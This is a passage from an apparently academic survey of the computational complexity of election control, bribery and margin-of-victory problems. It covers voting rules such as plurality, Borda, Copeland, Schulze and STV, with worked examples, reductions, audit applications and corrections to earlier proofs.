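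Both rules also resist DCDV and destructive bribery, and Copeland does so for every tie value. Faliszewski and colleagues found one exception. When voters may have cyclic preferences, a simple greedy algorithm solves destructive microbribery for every tie value, not just 0 and 1.

### Why no sensible rule is immune

A voting rule is susceptible to constructive control by adding voters exactly when it is susceptible to destructive control by deleting voters. Suppose p is not the sole winner of an election but becomes the sole winner when some voters are added. Then deleting those voters from the larger election stops p from being the sole winner. Conversely, if deleting some voters stops p from being the sole winner, adding them back makes p the sole winner again. The same argument links constructive control by deleting voters with destructive control by adding them. It works in either winner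 model, provided both goals use the same one.

This duality concerns only whether an attack can ever succeed, not how hard it is to find one. Under approval voting, for example, constructive control by adding voters is NP-hard, while destructive control by deleting voters is easy. A chair who deletes voters can choose among all the voters present, not just those another chair added.

Almost every voting rule is susceptible to control. Suppose that voters who all cast the same ballot, with p ranked first, keep joining an election. Once they outnumber the other voters, p has a majority of first places and beats every rival in a pairwise contest, which is enough to win under plurality, STV, Bucklin, Condorcet, Copeland, maximin, Schulze and ranked pairs. Ten such ballots would suffice in the election with nine voters. Under Borda, each added ballot gains p at least one point on every rival,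 so Ada, who trails Ben by eight points, needs at most nine.

Under veto, adding identical ballots lets Ada gain on only one rival, so the chair can instead add ballots in groups of three. All three ballots rank Ada first, and each ranks a different rival last: Ben, Cleo or Dan. Ada therefore gains one point on every rival with each group. She starts six points behind Ben and Cleo, so she wins alone after seven groups.

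The general property, called continuity, is that if p wins alone in some group of ballots, then adding enough copies of that group to any fixed set of other ballots makes p the sole winner. Suppose a rule has this property and every candidate can win alone in some election. Then adding voters can make a losing candidate win, and can also unseat a sole winner. The rule is therefore susceptible to both constructive and destructive control by adding voters and, by the duality, to both kinds of control by deleting voters.

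### The margin of victory

The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for the set of winners to change. Under plurality it is half the gap between the top two candidates, rounded up, so it is two in the election that Ada wins with 50 votes to Cleo's 47. If a rule always elects exactly one candidate, deciding whether the margin is at most k is the same as deciding whether a briber can unseat the winner by rewriting at most k ballots. Xia made this connection and used it to find the complexity of both problems for many rules.

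If ties are possible, destructive bribery and the margin of victory problem can differ in complexity. *The Margin of Victory in Schulze, Cup, and Copeland Elections* (Reisch, Rothe and Schend, 2014) describes a rule under which a fixed candidate p always wins, jointly with the winner of a cup election among the others. (A cup election is a knockout tournament in which a majority of voters decides each match.) Destructive bribery is trivial under this rule, since bribery cannot stop p from winning and every other candidate at best shares the victory. The margin, however, depends on how many ballots must be changed to produce a different cup winner, and that problem is NP-complete.

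| Rule | Is the margin at most k? | Fast approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, Borda and all other scoring rules | polynomial time | not needed |
| Approval, Bucklin, plurality with a runoff between the top two | polynomial time | not needed |
| Maximin | NP-complete | at most twice the true margin |
| Copeland | NP-complete | within a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates |
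| STV, ranked pairs | NP-complete, even for k = 1 | none that always stays below twice the true margin, unless P = NP |
| Schulze, cup | NP-complete | not studied in these papers |

For maximin, a simple algorithm approximates the margin of victory within a factor of two. Suppose the winner's score is g higher than the runner-up's. Changing one ballot can lower the winner's score by at most one and raise the runner-up's by at most one, so the margin is at least g/2. The algorithm finds the winner's worst pairwise contest, takes g ballots that support the winner in it, and rewrites them with the runner-up first and the winner last. This lowers the winner's score by g, so g changes are always enough.

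For Copeland and maximin, trying every group of k voters also works when k is small and fixed, because it is always clear how to fill in their ballots. Under STV, even one ballot is hard to fill in, because its lower places affect the order in which candidates are eliminated. Xia's proof starts from Bartholdi and Orlin's result that manipulation by a single voter is NP-complete under STV.

Suppose that n − 1 people have voted, at least one of them for c, and that one more voter, the manipulator, wants c to win. Xia inserts a new candidate d directly below c on each of the n − 1 ballots and adds n ballots that rank d first, so that d wins with a majority. Changing a single ballot can change the winner only if it is one of those n. If one of them is replaced by the ballot a successful manipulator would cast, with d added at the bottom, the other candidates are eliminated in the same order as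 in the original election, and c beats d in the final round by n votes to n − 1. If d faces anyone other than c in the final round, d has gained at least one of c's ballots and wins. A single changed ballot can therefore change the winner exactly when the manipulator can succeed.

Xia also considered how large margins usually are. If n voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, and every ranking has some chance of appearing, then as n grows the margin is very likely to be proportional either to n or to its square root, depending on the rule and the distribution. With a million voters, the square root is only a thousand. The theorem covers all the rules that Xia studied.

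### Audits and instant-runoff elections

Election officials need to know the margin of victory as much as bribers do, so hardness that protects against bribery also hinders officials. They use the margin in post-election audits, which compare a random sample of paper ballots with the electronic records. If the announced result is wrong, the number of wrongly recorded ballots must be at least the margin. With 100,000 ballots and a margin of 1,000, at least 1% of the records would be wrong, and a random sample of 300 ballots would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. With a margin of 100, the sample would have to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Risk-limiting audits use the margin to keep the chance of confirming a wrong result below a chosen level, although their sample sizes also depend on how they treat small errors.

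For instant-runoff voting (IRV), the single-winner form of STV, people often use the last-round margin, half the gap between the final two candidates, in place of the true margin of victory. It can be far too high, because changing fewer ballots may be enough to eliminate the winner in an earlier round. *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (Blom, Teague and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the Australian seat of Balmain in 2011, where the Greens won with a last-round margin of 1,239 votes. At an earlier elimination they were only 775 votes ahead of another candidate, so changing 388 ballots would have eliminated them. An audit planned around the last-round margin would have sampled about a third as many ballots as it should.

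In *Computing the Margin of Victory in IRV Elections* (2011), Magrino, Rivest and Shen gave a method for computing exact margins and conjectured that the problem was NP-complete, which Xia later proved. David Cary worked on estimating the margin in the same year. The method of Magrino and colleagues solved 24 of 25 American elections in up to several hundred seconds each, but did not finish the other within 12 hours. Blom and colleagues solved each of these elections in less than two seconds. Their algorithm searches through elimination orders that end with a different winner, and abandons a partial order once it would require changing more ballots than the best solution found so far. Despite the problem's NP-hardness, a briber could use this algorithm to compute the margins of these elections.

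*Computing the Margin of Victory in Preferential Parliamentary Elections* (2017) examines how many ballots must change for the winner to come from a chosen set of losing candidates. This problem is the ordinary margin of victory when the set contains every losing candidate, and constructive bribery when it contains only one.

An auditor can safely use a lower bound on the margin, because underestimating the margin only means checking more ballots than necessary, while overestimating it may let a wrong result stand. *Efficient Lower Bounding of Single Transferable Vote Election Margins* (2025) looks for such bounds for STV.

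Margins also matter when officials add random noise to the counts so that nobody can work out how an individual voted. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) examines when this noise can change the winner. Under plurality with a runoff, the noise can put the wrong candidates into the second round or reverse the result there, and the paper analyses these two errors separately.

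## Where scoring rules turn from easy to hard

Under plurality, a chair or briber can quickly find the fewest voters to add, delete or bribe to make a candidate win, whereas under approval voting the same problems are NP-hard. k-approval, in which every voter gives a point to their top k candidates, lies between these two rules. In k-veto, every voter gives a point to all but their bottom k candidates. In *The Complexity of Manipulating k-Approval Elections*, Andrew Lin found the exact value of k at which each problem becomes NP-complete. His results allow any number of candidates and count a tie for first place as a win.

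| Problem | k-approval | k-veto |
|---|---|---|
| CCAV | NP-complete from k = 4 | NP-complete from k = 3 |
| CCDV | NP-complete from k = 3 | NP-complete from k = 4 |
| Bribery | NP-complete from k = 3 | NP-complete from k = 4 |

For every smaller k, the problem is solvable in polynomial time.

Whether control is easy or hard depends on how many rivals a useful ballot approves or vetoes. Under k-approval, a chair who adds voters wants only those who approve of p, and each of them also approves of k − 1 rivals. A chair who deletes voters wants only those who do not approve of p, and each of them approves of k rivals. Under k-veto, the voters worth adding veto k rivals, while those worth deleting veto p and k − 1 rivals. In all four cases, the problem is easy if the number of rivals is at most two and NP-complete if it is three or more.

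### Ballots as edges of a graph

Suppose that seven people vote under 2-approval and the chair wants Ben to tie for first. One voter approves of Ben and Hal. The other six approve of these pairs:

- Ada and Cleo
- Cleo and Dan
- Dan and Eve
- Eve and Fay
- Fay and Gus
- Gus and Ada

Ben and Hal have one approval each and the other six candidates have two, so the chair must remove at least one approval from each of the six. If we draw these six candidates as points and each of the six ballots as a line between two of them, we get a hexagon. A set of lines that touches every point is called an edge cover, and the chair needs the smallest one.

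To find one, the chair can start with a matching, a set of lines that share no points, such as Ada–Cleo and Eve–Fay. This leaves Dan and Gus untouched. No line joins them, so covering each separately would bring the total to four deletions. But the path Dan–Eve–Fay–Gus connects them, and only its middle line is in the matching. Replacing Eve–Fay with Dan–Eve and Fay–Gus makes the matching larger, so the chair needs only three deletions, after which all eight candidates tie with one approval each.

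If no such path can enlarge a matching, the matching is as large as possible, and polynomial-time algorithms can find these paths. Adding one line for each point still untouched then gives a smallest edge cover. In other elections, some rivals may lead p by several approvals, so their points need to be touched more than once, and several voters may cast the same ballot, so several lines may join the same two points. Lin showed that the problem is still easy with both of these changes.

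Adding voters under 3-approval also leads to a graph. Each useful voter approves of p and two rivals, so the rivals can be drawn as points and each voter as a line joining two of them. If the chair adds q of these voters, p gains q approvals, which determines how many approvals each rival can gain without passing p. The chair therefore needs to choose q lines so that no point has more than its permitted number, which is a matching problem.

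A briber under 2-approval also has to decide who gets the second approval on each new ballot. In the example, one bribe is enough, because if the voter for Ada and Cleo switches to Ben and Hal, Ben has two approvals and nobody has more. For the general case, Lin's algorithm goes through each possible number of bribed voters who approve of two rivals that have to lose approvals, and solves an edge-cover problem for each number.

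Filling in the new ballots is easy for every k. Each should approve of p and the k − 1 candidates who currently have the lowest scores. As under approval voting, the hard part is choosing whose ballots to replace.

### Ballots as triples

Choosing disjoint pairs is a matching problem, but choosing disjoint triples is as hard as X3C. A short hardness proof for adding voters under 3-veto uses the 3k elements of an X3C instance, p and two companions of p as the candidates. The one registered voter vetoes p and the companions. Each set in the instance becomes an unregistered voter who vetoes its three elements, and the chair may add k of these voters.

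Since p has one veto, p can win only if every element receives at least one veto. The k added voters cast 3k vetoes in total, so each element must receive exactly one. The sets of the added voters therefore form an exact cover. In the puzzle with the sets 123, 456, 789 and 147, adding the first three voters leaves all 12 candidates with one veto each.

The proof for adding voters under 4-approval is almost the same as the one for approval voting, where each unregistered voter approves of p and three elements. The proof for bribery under 3-approval needs more care because every ballot must contain exactly three approvals, including the ballots that only set up the initial scores. Lin has most of the voters who cast those ballots approve of two elements and a filler candidate with no other support. As under approval voting, the briber can then succeed only by bribing set voters whose sets form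 an exact cover.

### Every pure scoring rule

A general scoring rule needs a list of points for each number of candidates. These lists could be unrelated, so a rule might be plurality when the number of candidates is even and veto when it is odd. A scoring rule is pure if adding a candidate inserts one number into the list and leaves the others unchanged. Plurality's list grows from 1, 0, 0 to 1, 0, 0, 0, and Borda's from 2, 1, 0 to 3, 2, 1, 0. The Dowdall rule, which Nauru uses to elect its parliament, is also pure. It gives 1 point for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on.

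Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2014), in *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules*, determined the complexity of CCAV for every pure scoring rule whose points are rational numbers computable in polynomial time. Edith Hemaspaandra and Henning Schnoor did the same for CCDV and bribery in *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules*. These results are called dichotomy theorems because they show that every case is either in P or NP-complete, although problems of intermediate difficulty exist if P and NP differ.

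| Points from first place to last | CCAV | CCDV and bribery |
|---|---|---|
| α, β, 0, …, 0 | polynomial time | polynomial time for plurality and 2-approval, otherwise NP-complete |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, …, 0 (3-approval) | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| 0, …, 0, −β, −α | polynomial time for veto and 2-veto, otherwise NP-complete | polynomial time |
| 1, …, 1, 0, 0, 0 (3-veto) | NP-complete | polynomial time |
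| 2, 1, …, 1, 0 | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| All other pure rules, including Borda | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Here α ≥ β ≥ 0 and α > 0. The rule that gives every place the same points is trivially easy. Negative points are used only for convenience, since adding the same number to the points for every place never changes the winner.

The first row includes rules such as 3, 2, 0, …, 0, where a chair adding voters may have to choose between voters who rank p first and voters who rank p second. Two voters who rank p first and different rivals second give p six points and no rival more than two, so p gains at least four points on every rival. Two voters who rank p second give p only four points, so they are never a better choice.

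An algorithm therefore needs to consider only two kinds of plan. One kind adds at most one voter who ranks p second. In the other, any voters left out who rank p first all have the same second choice. There are few enough cases of each kind to try them all, and completing a plan is easy because each remaining ballot helps only one rival.

The rule 2, 1, …, 1, 0 is equivalent to 1, 0, …, 0, −1, so each ballot in effect moves a point from its last candidate to its first. Suppose that two registered voters rank Ada first and Dan last. Ada has 2 points, Dan has −2, and Ben and Cleo have 0. Of four unregistered voters, two rank Cleo first and Ada last, and two rank Dan first and Cleo last. If the chair adds all four, two points move from Ada to Cleo and two from Cleo to Dan, so everyone ties at 0. Since points only move between candidates, a minimum-cost flow algorithm can find the fewest ballots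 the chair must add for Ben to win.

The rule 3, 1, …, 1, 0 is equivalent to 2, 0, …, 0, −1, so each ballot gives its first candidate more than it takes from its last. After the same four additions, Ada, Cleo and Dan have 2 points each and Ben still has 0. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that CCAV is NP-complete for this rule. This is the only part of their classification that depends on the sizes of the points, rather than just on which places are worth more than others.

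### From adding voters to deleting them

The two columns of results mirror each other because deleting a ballot changes the score gaps between candidates in the same way as adding the reversed ballot under the dual rule. The dual rule negates the original points and lists them in reverse order. For example, k-veto is the dual of k-approval. The easy cases of CCDV therefore follow from those of CCAV.

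The hard cases follow less directly. A hardness proof for CCAV can use registered voters to set up the initial scores, because the chair cannot remove them. In a proof for CCDV, the chair may delete any voter, so the construction has to make it unattractive to delete the voters who set up those scores.

Hemaspaandra and Schnoor sometimes use a chain of dummy candidates to keep the chair from deleting certain ballots. Under the rule 1, 0, …, 0, −2, suppose such a ballot ranks the dummy d₁ last, and d₁ is tied with p. Deleting the ballot gives d₁ two points, so the chair must also delete two ballots that rank d₁ first. Those two ballots rank a second dummy, d₂, last, so d₂ gains four points and the chair must delete four more ballots. The number doubles at every step, so a chain of ten dummies forces the chair to make more than a thousand deletions.

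Bribery is easy for the same scoring rules as CCDV, but a briber may need to target voters whom a chair would never delete. Suppose that a candidate loses three points for each last place and one point for each second-last place, in an election with seven voters and seven candidates (p and a through f).

| Number of voters | Second-last | Last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | a |
| 1 | p | b |
| 1 | p | c |
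| 2 | e | f |
| 2 | f | e |

Candidate d leads with 0 points. Candidates p, a, b and c have −3 each, and e and f have −8 each. The briber can make p tie for first by paying one of the last four voters to rank p first and d last. Bribing the voter who ranks a last would raise p to −2 but would also raise a to 0. To bring both a and d down to p's score, the briber would have to put both in last place on the new ballot.

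CCDV and bribery also differ when some voters cannot be deleted or bribed. If CCDV is easy under a rule, it never becomes NP-complete when the chair cannot delete some of the voters. But under the rule 0, …, 0, −1, −2, bribery becomes NP-complete if some voters refuse all bribes.

### Where Borda belongs

Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that CCAV is NP-complete whenever, for some number of candidates, fourth place is worth more than third-last place. Borda meets this condition with seven candidates, where these places are worth 3 points and 2. The reduction depends on where the points drop between the two places. If they drop near the top, the first few places are worth more than the rest, so the rule behaves like 4-approval. It behaves like 3-veto if they drop near the bottom. For CCDV and bribery, the corresponding condition is that third place is worth more than fourth-last, which Borda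 also meets.

These results for Borda date from 2014 for CCAV and 2016 for CCDV. Borda is its own dual, but that alone did not extend the hardness of adding voters to deleting them, because the chair can delete any voter. In *Weighted Electoral Control*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2015) credit Russell's 2007 thesis with an earlier hardness result for Borda with weighted voters, where the limit applies to the total weight added or deleted.

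### Few candidates and weighted voters

All the hardness results for voters of equal weight depend on the number of candidates being unlimited. When that number is fixed, trying every collection of ballots takes polynomial time, as it does for swap bribery. Giving each voter a different price makes little difference, since the briber can buy the cheapest voters with each ranking.

Weights can make these problems hard even with three candidates. Sweden introduced a weighted voting system in 1866 that gave some wealthy rural voters as many as 5,000 votes each, and three people could decide the result in a tenth of the districts. The standard model of weighted control still limits the number of voters added or deleted, not their weight.

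| Rule, with a fixed number of at least three candidates | Weighted CCAV and CCDV | Weighted bribery | Weighted and priced bribery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| k-approval for k of 2 or more, including veto | polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rules with at least three different point values, including Borda | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

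In a 2006 paper, Faliszewski and colleagues showed that weighted bribery is easy if second place is worth no more than last place, and NP-complete otherwise. They also showed that if voters have prices as well as weights, the problem is NP-complete unless all places are worth the same.

The condition for weighted bribery is the same as for weighted manipulation, for reasons that can be seen in the veto rule. Suppose that a and b each lead p by 5 points, and six manipulators have weights 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1. For p to catch up with both, the manipulators who veto a must have a total weight of at least 5, and so must those who veto b. The weights add up to 10, so the manipulators must split into two groups of equal weight, and deciding whether such a split exists is the Partition problem. As explained earlier, the hardness of Partition carries over to bribery if the heaviest voters serve as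 the manipulators.

A chair has an easier task under k-approval because the ballots are already filled in. With four candidates and 2-approval, the useful voters to add approve of the chair's preferred candidate, p, and one of three rivals, so they form three groups. The chair should add the heaviest voters from each group and only has to decide how many to take from each. If the chair can add at most ten voters, there are at most 11³ = 1,331 combinations to try.

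Under Borda, adding the heaviest voters can be a mistake. Faliszewski and colleagues give an example with one registered voter of weight 1, who ranks the candidates b, p, a. Two unregistered voters, with weights 1 and 2, both rank them a, p, b. Adding the lighter voter produces a three-way tie, but adding the heavier one makes candidate a win.

This example becomes a hardness proof if the registered voter has weight 5 and the unregistered voters have weights 3, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Then b leads p by 5 points, and p leads a by 5. Each unit of added weight reduces both leads by one point, so p wins only if the added voters weigh exactly 5 in total. The same approach works for every scoring rule with at least three different point values.

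Faliszewski and colleagues also proved that weighted voter control is NP-hard for every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when one exists. In their construction for the same list of weights, a registered voter of weight 1 ranks the candidates p, a, b, and one of weight 10 ranks them b, p, a. The unregistered voters have weights 6, 2, 2, 4, 4 and 2, and all rank the candidates a, p, b. The Condorcet winner is b if the chair adds a total weight below 10 and a if the total is above 10. If the total is exactly 10, p beats each rival by 11 to 10. Every possible addition therefore produces a Condorcet winner, so the proof does not depend on what a rule does when there is none. Weighted manipulation is easy under Condorcet voting, since all the manipulators can rank p first.

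### Weighted control with many candidates

When the number of candidates is unlimited, each threshold at which control becomes hard is one lower with weighted voters than with unweighted ones. Weighted CCAV is NP-complete from 3-approval and 2-veto onward, and weighted CCDV from 2-approval and 3-veto onward. In all four cases, the problem becomes hard once a ballot worth adding or deleting approves (or, under veto, vetoes) two of the preferred candidate's rivals. Faliszewski and colleagues showed that weighted CCDV under 2-approval is hard even when voters have only two different weights, such as 1 and 2.

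They also found approximation algorithms. For deletion under k-approval, a greedy method goes from heaviest to lightest through the voters who do not approve of p, and deletes each one who approves of a rival still ahead of p. This takes at most k times the minimum number of deletions. Each rival loses its heaviest supporters among these voters first, so the total is at most the sum of the numbers needed for each rival separately. The best plan needs at least that sum divided by k, because each deletion reduces the lead of at most k rivals.

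A similar greedy method for adding voters under k-approval also adds at most k times the minimum number, although this is harder to prove. For deleting voters under k-approval and adding voters under k-veto, an algorithm for covering problems improves the guarantee to a factor that grows only logarithmically with k.

These methods require that the chair can easily tell whether a successful plan exists, which is as simple under k-approval as under approval voting. For weighted Borda elections, no approximation guarantee for adding voters is possible unless P equals NP. The proof, a reduction from Partition, places no limit on how many of the unregistered voters the chair may add, so even finding one successful set is NP-hard. The same is true of every rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

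## Which voting rules resist voter control and bribery

The table compares plurality and Borda, which award points for places in a ranking, with nine other rules. V means vulnerable and R means resistant. The results assume that voters have equal weights and prices and that the number of candidates is unlimited. The bribery column covers only bribery intended to make a candidate win.

| Rule | CCAV | DCAV | CCDV | DCDV | Bribery |
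|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | V | V | V | V | V |
| Approval | R | V | R | V | R |
| Condorcet | R | V | R | V | R |
| Borda | R | V | R | V | R |
| Bucklin | R | V | R | V | R |
| Fallback | R | V | R | V | R |
| Normalized range voting | R | V | R | V | R |
| Copeland, any tie value | R | R | R | R | R |
| Maximin | R | R | R | R | R |
| Schulze | R | R | R | R | R |
| Ranked pairs, fixed tie-breaking | R | R | R | R | R |

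The rules in the table fall into three groups. Plurality is vulnerable to all five attacks. The next six rules resist attackers who want to make a candidate win, but not a chair who only wants to keep a candidate from winning. The last four rules resist all five attacks.

Earlier sections explained the results for plurality, approval, Condorcet, Borda and maximin, except the one for Condorcet bribery, which follows from the Copeland proof below. Gábor Erdélyi and colleagues classified voter control for Bucklin and fallback between 2010 and 2015, and Faliszewski, Reisch, Rothe and Schend added bribery results for both rules in 2015. Curtis Menton classified voter control for normalized range voting in 2013. The entries for Schulze and ranked pairs come from Parkes and Xia's *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs* (2012), except the bribery result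 for ranked pairs, which Xia proved.

The hardness proofs for approval voting also apply to fallback and normalized range voting. If enough voters approve of nobody, no candidate can reach a majority, and fallback elects the candidate with the most approvals. In normalized range voting, a ballot that gives some candidates the maximum score and the others 0 works like an approval ballot. Adding a candidate whom everyone scores 0 keeps normalization from changing the scores.

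Under Bucklin, destructive control is easy because the chair can consider one rival and one depth at a time. For example, the chair can stop Ada from winning alone by ensuring that a majority of voters rank Ben in the top two, that no more voters rank Ada there than Ben, and that Ada has no majority of first places. To check these conditions, the chair only needs to know whether each ballot ranks Ben in the top two and whether it ranks Ada first, second or lower. This gives six kinds of ballot, so the chair can try every combination of how many of each kind to add or delete, then repeat the search for other rivals and depths.

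### Copeland's resistance to constructive control

Researchers usually count eleven types of constructive control. Two involve adding or deleting voters, two involve splitting the voters into groups that hold preliminary rounds, and seven change or split the list of candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2009, proved that Copeland resists all eleven for every tie value strictly between 0 and 1, including the usual value of ½. It was the first natural rule with easily computed winners proved to do so, fifteen years after the search began. Plurality, the previous leader, resists all but three types, which are adding voters, deleting voters and one way of splitting them.

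Copeland is resistant for every tie value when the chair can add only a limited number of candidates. When the number is unlimited, Copeland is vulnerable at tie values 0 and 1. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick used the unlimited version when they defined candidate addition in 1992, and considered the choice between the two versions largely a matter of taste.

Suppose the chair wants p to win. If a draw is worth a full point, any new candidate who does not beat p gives p one point, the most anyone can gain from a newcomer. If a draw is worth nothing, a newcomer who draws with p gives p nothing, so the chair can leave that newcomer out. In both cases, the chair can add every newcomer who gives p a full point, then repeatedly remove any newcomer who scores at least as many points as p.

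This fails at tie values in between. When p ties with a newcomer, p scores more than a rival who loses to that newcomer but less than a rival who beats the newcomer. The chair therefore has to find a good combination of newcomers, which is NP-hard. Voter control and bribery are NP-hard for every tie value, but microbribery is not NP-hard for all of them.

### Two dummy candidates

In hardness proofs for bribery and for deleting voters, the attacker can also target the voters whose votes set the initial scores. Faliszewski and colleagues used two dummy candidates, u and v, to make bribing those voters useless.

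The reduction starts from an instance of Exact Cover by 3-Sets (X3C) with 3k elements, each of which lies in at least one set. The briber wants p to be the only winner and can change k ballots.

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 for each set | u, v, elements in the set, p, other elements |
| 1 for each set | elements outside the set, p, u, v, elements in the set |
| k | u, v, p, all elements |
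| k | v, u, p, all elements |
| k | u, all elements, p, v |
| k | v, all elements, p, u |
| 1 | all elements, p, u, v |

Before any bribes, u beats everyone. Both u and v lead p by 2k − 1 votes, and each element leads p by one. One bribe changes a margin by at most two, so k bribes cannot overturn u's other victories, which are all by at least 2k + 1 votes. The briber can make u lose only to p. Since u still beats everyone else, p has to beat every other candidate to finish with a higher score than u.

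To overtake the dummies u and v, p needs all k bribes to help it against both, so the briber must choose only voters who rank both above p. Without v, the best voters to bribe would be those who rank u first, then all the elements, then p, because each bribe would help p against u and every element. But these voters already rank p above v, so bribing even one of them leaves p behind v.

This leaves only the voters in the first, third and fourth rows to bribe. For each element, at least one bribed voter must have originally ranked it above p. The voters in the third and fourth rows already rank p above all the elements, and each voter in the first row ranks only three elements above p. Since there are 3k elements, the briber must bribe k voters from the first row whose sets form an exact cover.

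The election for the puzzle with the sets 123, 456, 789 and 147 has 21 voters. At first p loses to u and v by 13 to 8 and to each element by 11 to 10. If the briber pays the voters for 123, 456 and 789 to move p to the top, p beats everyone by 11 to 10. If the briber pays the voters for 147, 456 and 789 instead, p still loses to elements 2 and 3 and has nine points to u's ten.

The number of voters is odd, so no contest can end in a draw and the proof works for every tie value. It also covers a briber who only wants to stop u from winning, because only p can overtake u. A larger construction with two more special candidates handles the versions that treat ties the other way. As *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* points out, the proof also shows that Condorcet voting resists bribery, since p wins here only by beating every other candidate.

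### Rules with more resistances

A chair can also use the same types of control to stop a candidate from winning, which is called destructive control and brings the total to 22 types. Copeland is vulnerable to all seven destructive attacks on the candidate list, so other researchers looked for rules that resist more of the 22.

One resistant rule is a version of approval voting called sincere-strategy preference-based approval voting (SP-AV). Steven Brams and Remzi Sanver proposed the original system, in which voters rank the candidates and draw a line below those they approve of. Erdélyi, Nowak and Rothe added a rule for moving the line when the chair changes the list of candidates. For example, if a voter approves only of Ada and the chair removes her, the line moves down so that the voter approves of the next candidate. With this addition, SP-AV resists 19 of the 22 attacks.

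Fallback voting and normalized range voting each resist 20 types of control. Bucklin voting resists at least 19. As of 2016, it was not known whether Bucklin also resists an attack that splits the voters into groups to stop a particular candidate from winning.

None of these four rules does better than ordinary approval voting against a chair who adds or deletes voters. All four resist the constructive forms of this control (CCAV and CCDV) but are vulnerable to the destructive forms (DCAV and DCDV). The additional attacks they resist involve changing the candidate list and, in most cases, splitting the voters.

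The gains against candidate control came with a loss of immunity. Under approval voting and ordinary range voting, adding candidates can never make a losing candidate win, because it leaves every voter's existing approvals or scores unchanged. Under normalized range voting it can, although working out which candidates to add is computationally hard. Suppose a voter scores Ada 10, Ben 4 and Cleo 0 on a scale from 0 to 10. If Ada is not on the list, the rule stretches the remaining scores to fill the scale, and Ben gets 10. Adding Ada brings Ben back down to 4, which could make one of his rivals win.

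These rules are also more demanding for voters. Many would find it hard to predict the effect of normalization, and fallback voting requires both approvals and a ranking. SP-AV may change voters' approvals after they have voted.

Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe had already constructed artificial hybrid rules that resist every standard type of control. A hybrid combines several ordinary rules, and the candidates' names determine which one applies. For instance, if the names, read as numbers, all leave the same remainder when divided by three, that remainder selects one of three rules. Otherwise a default rule applies. An election that is hard to control under one component rule can then remain hard to control under the hybrid, because one can give the candidates names that select that component.

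The purpose was to show that no general theorem could rule out complete resistance, and nobody proposed holding real elections this way. *Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (Menton and Singh, 2012) reported that no natural rule had yet been found that resisted all 22 types of control.

### Is Schulze resistant to destructive voter control?

The comparison table in the 2016 handbook lists Schulze voting as vulnerable to destructive control by adding voters (DCAV) and by deleting voters (DCDV), but the 2025 survey *Control in Computational Social Choice* lists it as resistant to both. The handbook credits Parkes and Xia and also Menton and Singh, but Menton and Singh's own table lists Schulze as resistant to both.

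The introduction to Parkes and Xia's paper describes destructive control by "deleting votes" as open for Schulze, but a later theorem proves that the problem is hard, so Schulze resists this form of control. The introduction's wording is probably a mistake, because the open cases in the paper's summary table are adding and deleting candidates.

Recall that under Schulze's rule, a chain of pairwise victories is as strong as its narrowest margin. In the proof for adding voters, the chair wants to stop d from winning alone, and the other candidates are a rival c and the 3k elements of an X3C puzzle with k of at least 2. The registered voters produce these margins:

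- c beats d by 2k votes.
- d beats each element by 6k votes.
- Each element beats c by 4k − 2 votes.
- All other contests are draws.

Parkes and Xia create such margins with a method that David McGarvey published in 1953. One voter ranks c first, d second and then the other candidates in some order. A second voter ranks those other candidates first, in reverse order, followed by c and then d. Together, the two voters increase c's margin over d by two and change no other margin.

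Each set has one unregistered voter, who ranks the elements in the set first, then c, then d, then the other elements. The chair can add at most k of these voters. Each added voter increases c's margin over d by one vote. It also increases the margins by which the three elements in the set beat c, and reduces the margins by which all the other elements beat c.

In the nine-element puzzle, c beats d by 6 votes. The strongest chain from d back to c can go through any element and has strength 10, so d wins alone. Adding the voters for 123, 456 and 789 raises c's margin over d to 9 and lowers each element's margin over c to 9. The strongest chains in each direction between c and d are then equal, so d no longer wins alone. If the chair instead adds the voters for 147, 456 and 789, elements 4 and 7 beat c by 11, so d still has a stronger chain to c than c has to d.

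Suppose the chair adds j voters and some element lies in t of their sets. Then c's margin over d is 2k + j, and that element's margin over c is 4k − 2 + 2t − j. For c to tie or beat d, j must be at least k − 1 + t. If the chair adds any voters, t is at least 1 for some element, so j must be at least k. Since j cannot exceed k, the chair must add exactly k voters, and no element may lie in two of their sets. The sets therefore form an exact cover. No element can tie or beat d, because d's margins over the elements remain too large.

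The proof for deletion uses set voters who rank d first and place c directly above the three elements in their set. Deleting such a voter changes the relevant margins in the same way the additions did. Parkes and Xia also rank c fairly high on the other ballots, so that the chair can succeed only by deleting set voters.

### Other corrections

Menton and Singh also published a proof that Schulze resists a chair who deletes candidates to make someone win. Maushagen, Niclaus and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample to that proof in *Toward Completing the Picture of Control in Schulze and Ranked Pairs Elections*. The proof used a reduction from 3SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a logical formula. The counterexample is a two-clause formula that can be satisfied, even though the chair cannot succeed in the corresponding election. Maushagen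 and colleagues repaired the proof by changing the ballots, so the result still holds.

Maushagen and colleagues also proved that the destructive version can be solved in polynomial time in the nonunique-winner model. Menton and Singh had earlier announced a polynomial-time algorithm for it but then listed the problem as open. It remains open in the unique-winner model. The complexity of destructive control by adding candidates is also still unknown for Schulze.

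Hemaspaandra and colleagues later corrected an algorithm in both the March 2006 technical report and the 2007 journal version of "Anyone but Him". The algorithm deals with an attack on approval voting in which the chair splits the voters into two groups to stop a candidate from winning alone. Each group holds a preliminary round, and all its winners advance. The old algorithm could give a wrong answer when certain groups of voters were empty. The correction restores the proof that approval voting is vulnerable to this attack, and does not affect the results on adding or deleting voters.

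All these results turned out to be correct, as did the 1992 claim about deleting voters under Condorcet voting, although its original proof was invalid. A correct entry in a table may therefore have relied on a faulty proof for years.

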